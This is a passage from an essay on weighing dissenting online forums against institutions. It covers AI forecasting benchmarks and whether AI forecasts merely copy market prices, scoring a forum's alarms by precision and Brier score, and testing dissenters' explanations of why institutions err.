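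Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledged that the adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests avoid the adjustment problem because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time.

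A more important objection to using an AI to judge dissenters is that it may simply repeat the crowd's view. An AI that starts from the market price is a poor check on a community that thinks the market is wrong. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 sets of forecasts, mostly from AI systems, against those prices. Of these, 442 did clearly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than the 50 for always answering "50 percent", and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they had added something to the price.

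Asking several AIs helps less than it seems to. When Metaculus surveyed makers of forecasting bots in spring 2026, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents were using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their bots probably share many of its mistakes, like forum members who read the same blogs.

It is also doubtful whether the bots' skill extends to novel events. Typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. About two-thirds of the yes/no questions in spring resolved "no". Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions but would have been bad in February 2020. Researchers can't easily test what today's systems would have predicted then, because the models learned about the pandemic in training.

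Alexander saw the difficulty in July 2026, when he asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. His own allies were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He had some grounds, since AI specialists have beaten superforecasters on AI progress. He also admitted that it looked bad to write about other people's stubbornness and then reject the first forecast that challenged his own views.

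AI may be more useful for checking the steps of an argument than for giving a verdict. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He says they are still sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. But an AI could quickly list, for example, every outbreak in the past 30 years that resembled the one a forum is worried about, and report how each ended.

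Some organisations already publish forecasts from different sources together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side, and includes the AIs' reasoning. When all of them disagree with a forum, its members should at least be able to say which step of that reasoning is wrong.

### Counting alarms

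Most forums have never made enough probability forecasts to score, but readers can still count their warnings. Suppose a community has raised 20 alarms and only one was followed by a disaster. Its precision, the share of its alarms that proved right, is 5 percent. An agency that raised four alarms, of which only the one for the same disaster proved right, has a precision of 25 percent. Someone who looked only at that disaster would rate them equally, because both warned of it.

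The lower precision doesn't by itself make the community a worse forecaster. If it gave each of the 20 events a 5 percent chance, it was perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.0475. If the agency gave its four events a 25 percent chance and the other 16 no chance, it scores 0.0375, only slightly better. If the community's posts implied a 90 percent chance every time, it scores 0.77. How well the community forecast depends on how likely it thought an event was when it raised an alarm, which is another reason to ask for probabilities.

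The alarms may also be worth following even if only 5 percent are correct, since someone who can prepare easily should act at a lower probability than that. Following the agency would mean preparing four times instead of 20, so the community is the better guide only if the agency's warning comes too late to help. ProMED's reports of undiagnosed diseases are even less precise, with about one international emergency for every 90 reports, but doctors still find them worth reading.

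The precision estimates are very uncertain because there were so few real disasters. The 95 percent range for the agency's long-run precision runs from under 1 percent to 81 percent, and the community's from 0.1 to 25 percent. The list of alarms must also include the forgotten ones. To check a forum's record on epidemics, a researcher could take every outbreak the WHO has listed since the forum began and search for what members wrote about each one at the time.

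### Reasons for the institution's mistake

Dissenters usually have an explanation for why the institution is silent or wrong. Such explanations are easy to invent, since every institution has budgets, reputations and careers to protect. A useful explanation also predicts other mistakes by the institution, which readers can look for.

The claim that Wall Street analysts publish low profit forecasts to please companies is a good one. If it is true, their forecasts should generally be too low, as they were in the first study of whisper numbers, and a reader can correct the next one upward.

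The explanations for the CDC's mistakes in early 2020 cast doubt on fewer of its claims than its critics realised. Its focus on screening travellers was a good reason to distrust its count of local cases, but not its advice about parcels from China.

Officials did adopt a cheap COVID drug when a large trial showed that it worked. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients, and the National Health Service began using it the same day. This is evidence against some supporters' argument that officials ignored ivermectin because it was cheap and nobody could profit from it.

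Researchers don't seem to have tested whether dissenters with better explanations are right more often, so this test rests on examples and logic. Readers can make it more rigorous by counting the institution's errors. Suppose that 40 percent of the institution's statements on a certain kind of subject should be wrong if the dissenters' explanation is true, and about 10 percent if it is false. If a reader checks ten past statements, finding four errors is about 22 times likelier if the explanation is true, and finding only one is about ten times likelier if it is false. The reader has to choose the ten statements before looking up which were wrong, because critics of an institution will already know its mistakes and could bias the sample by picking them.
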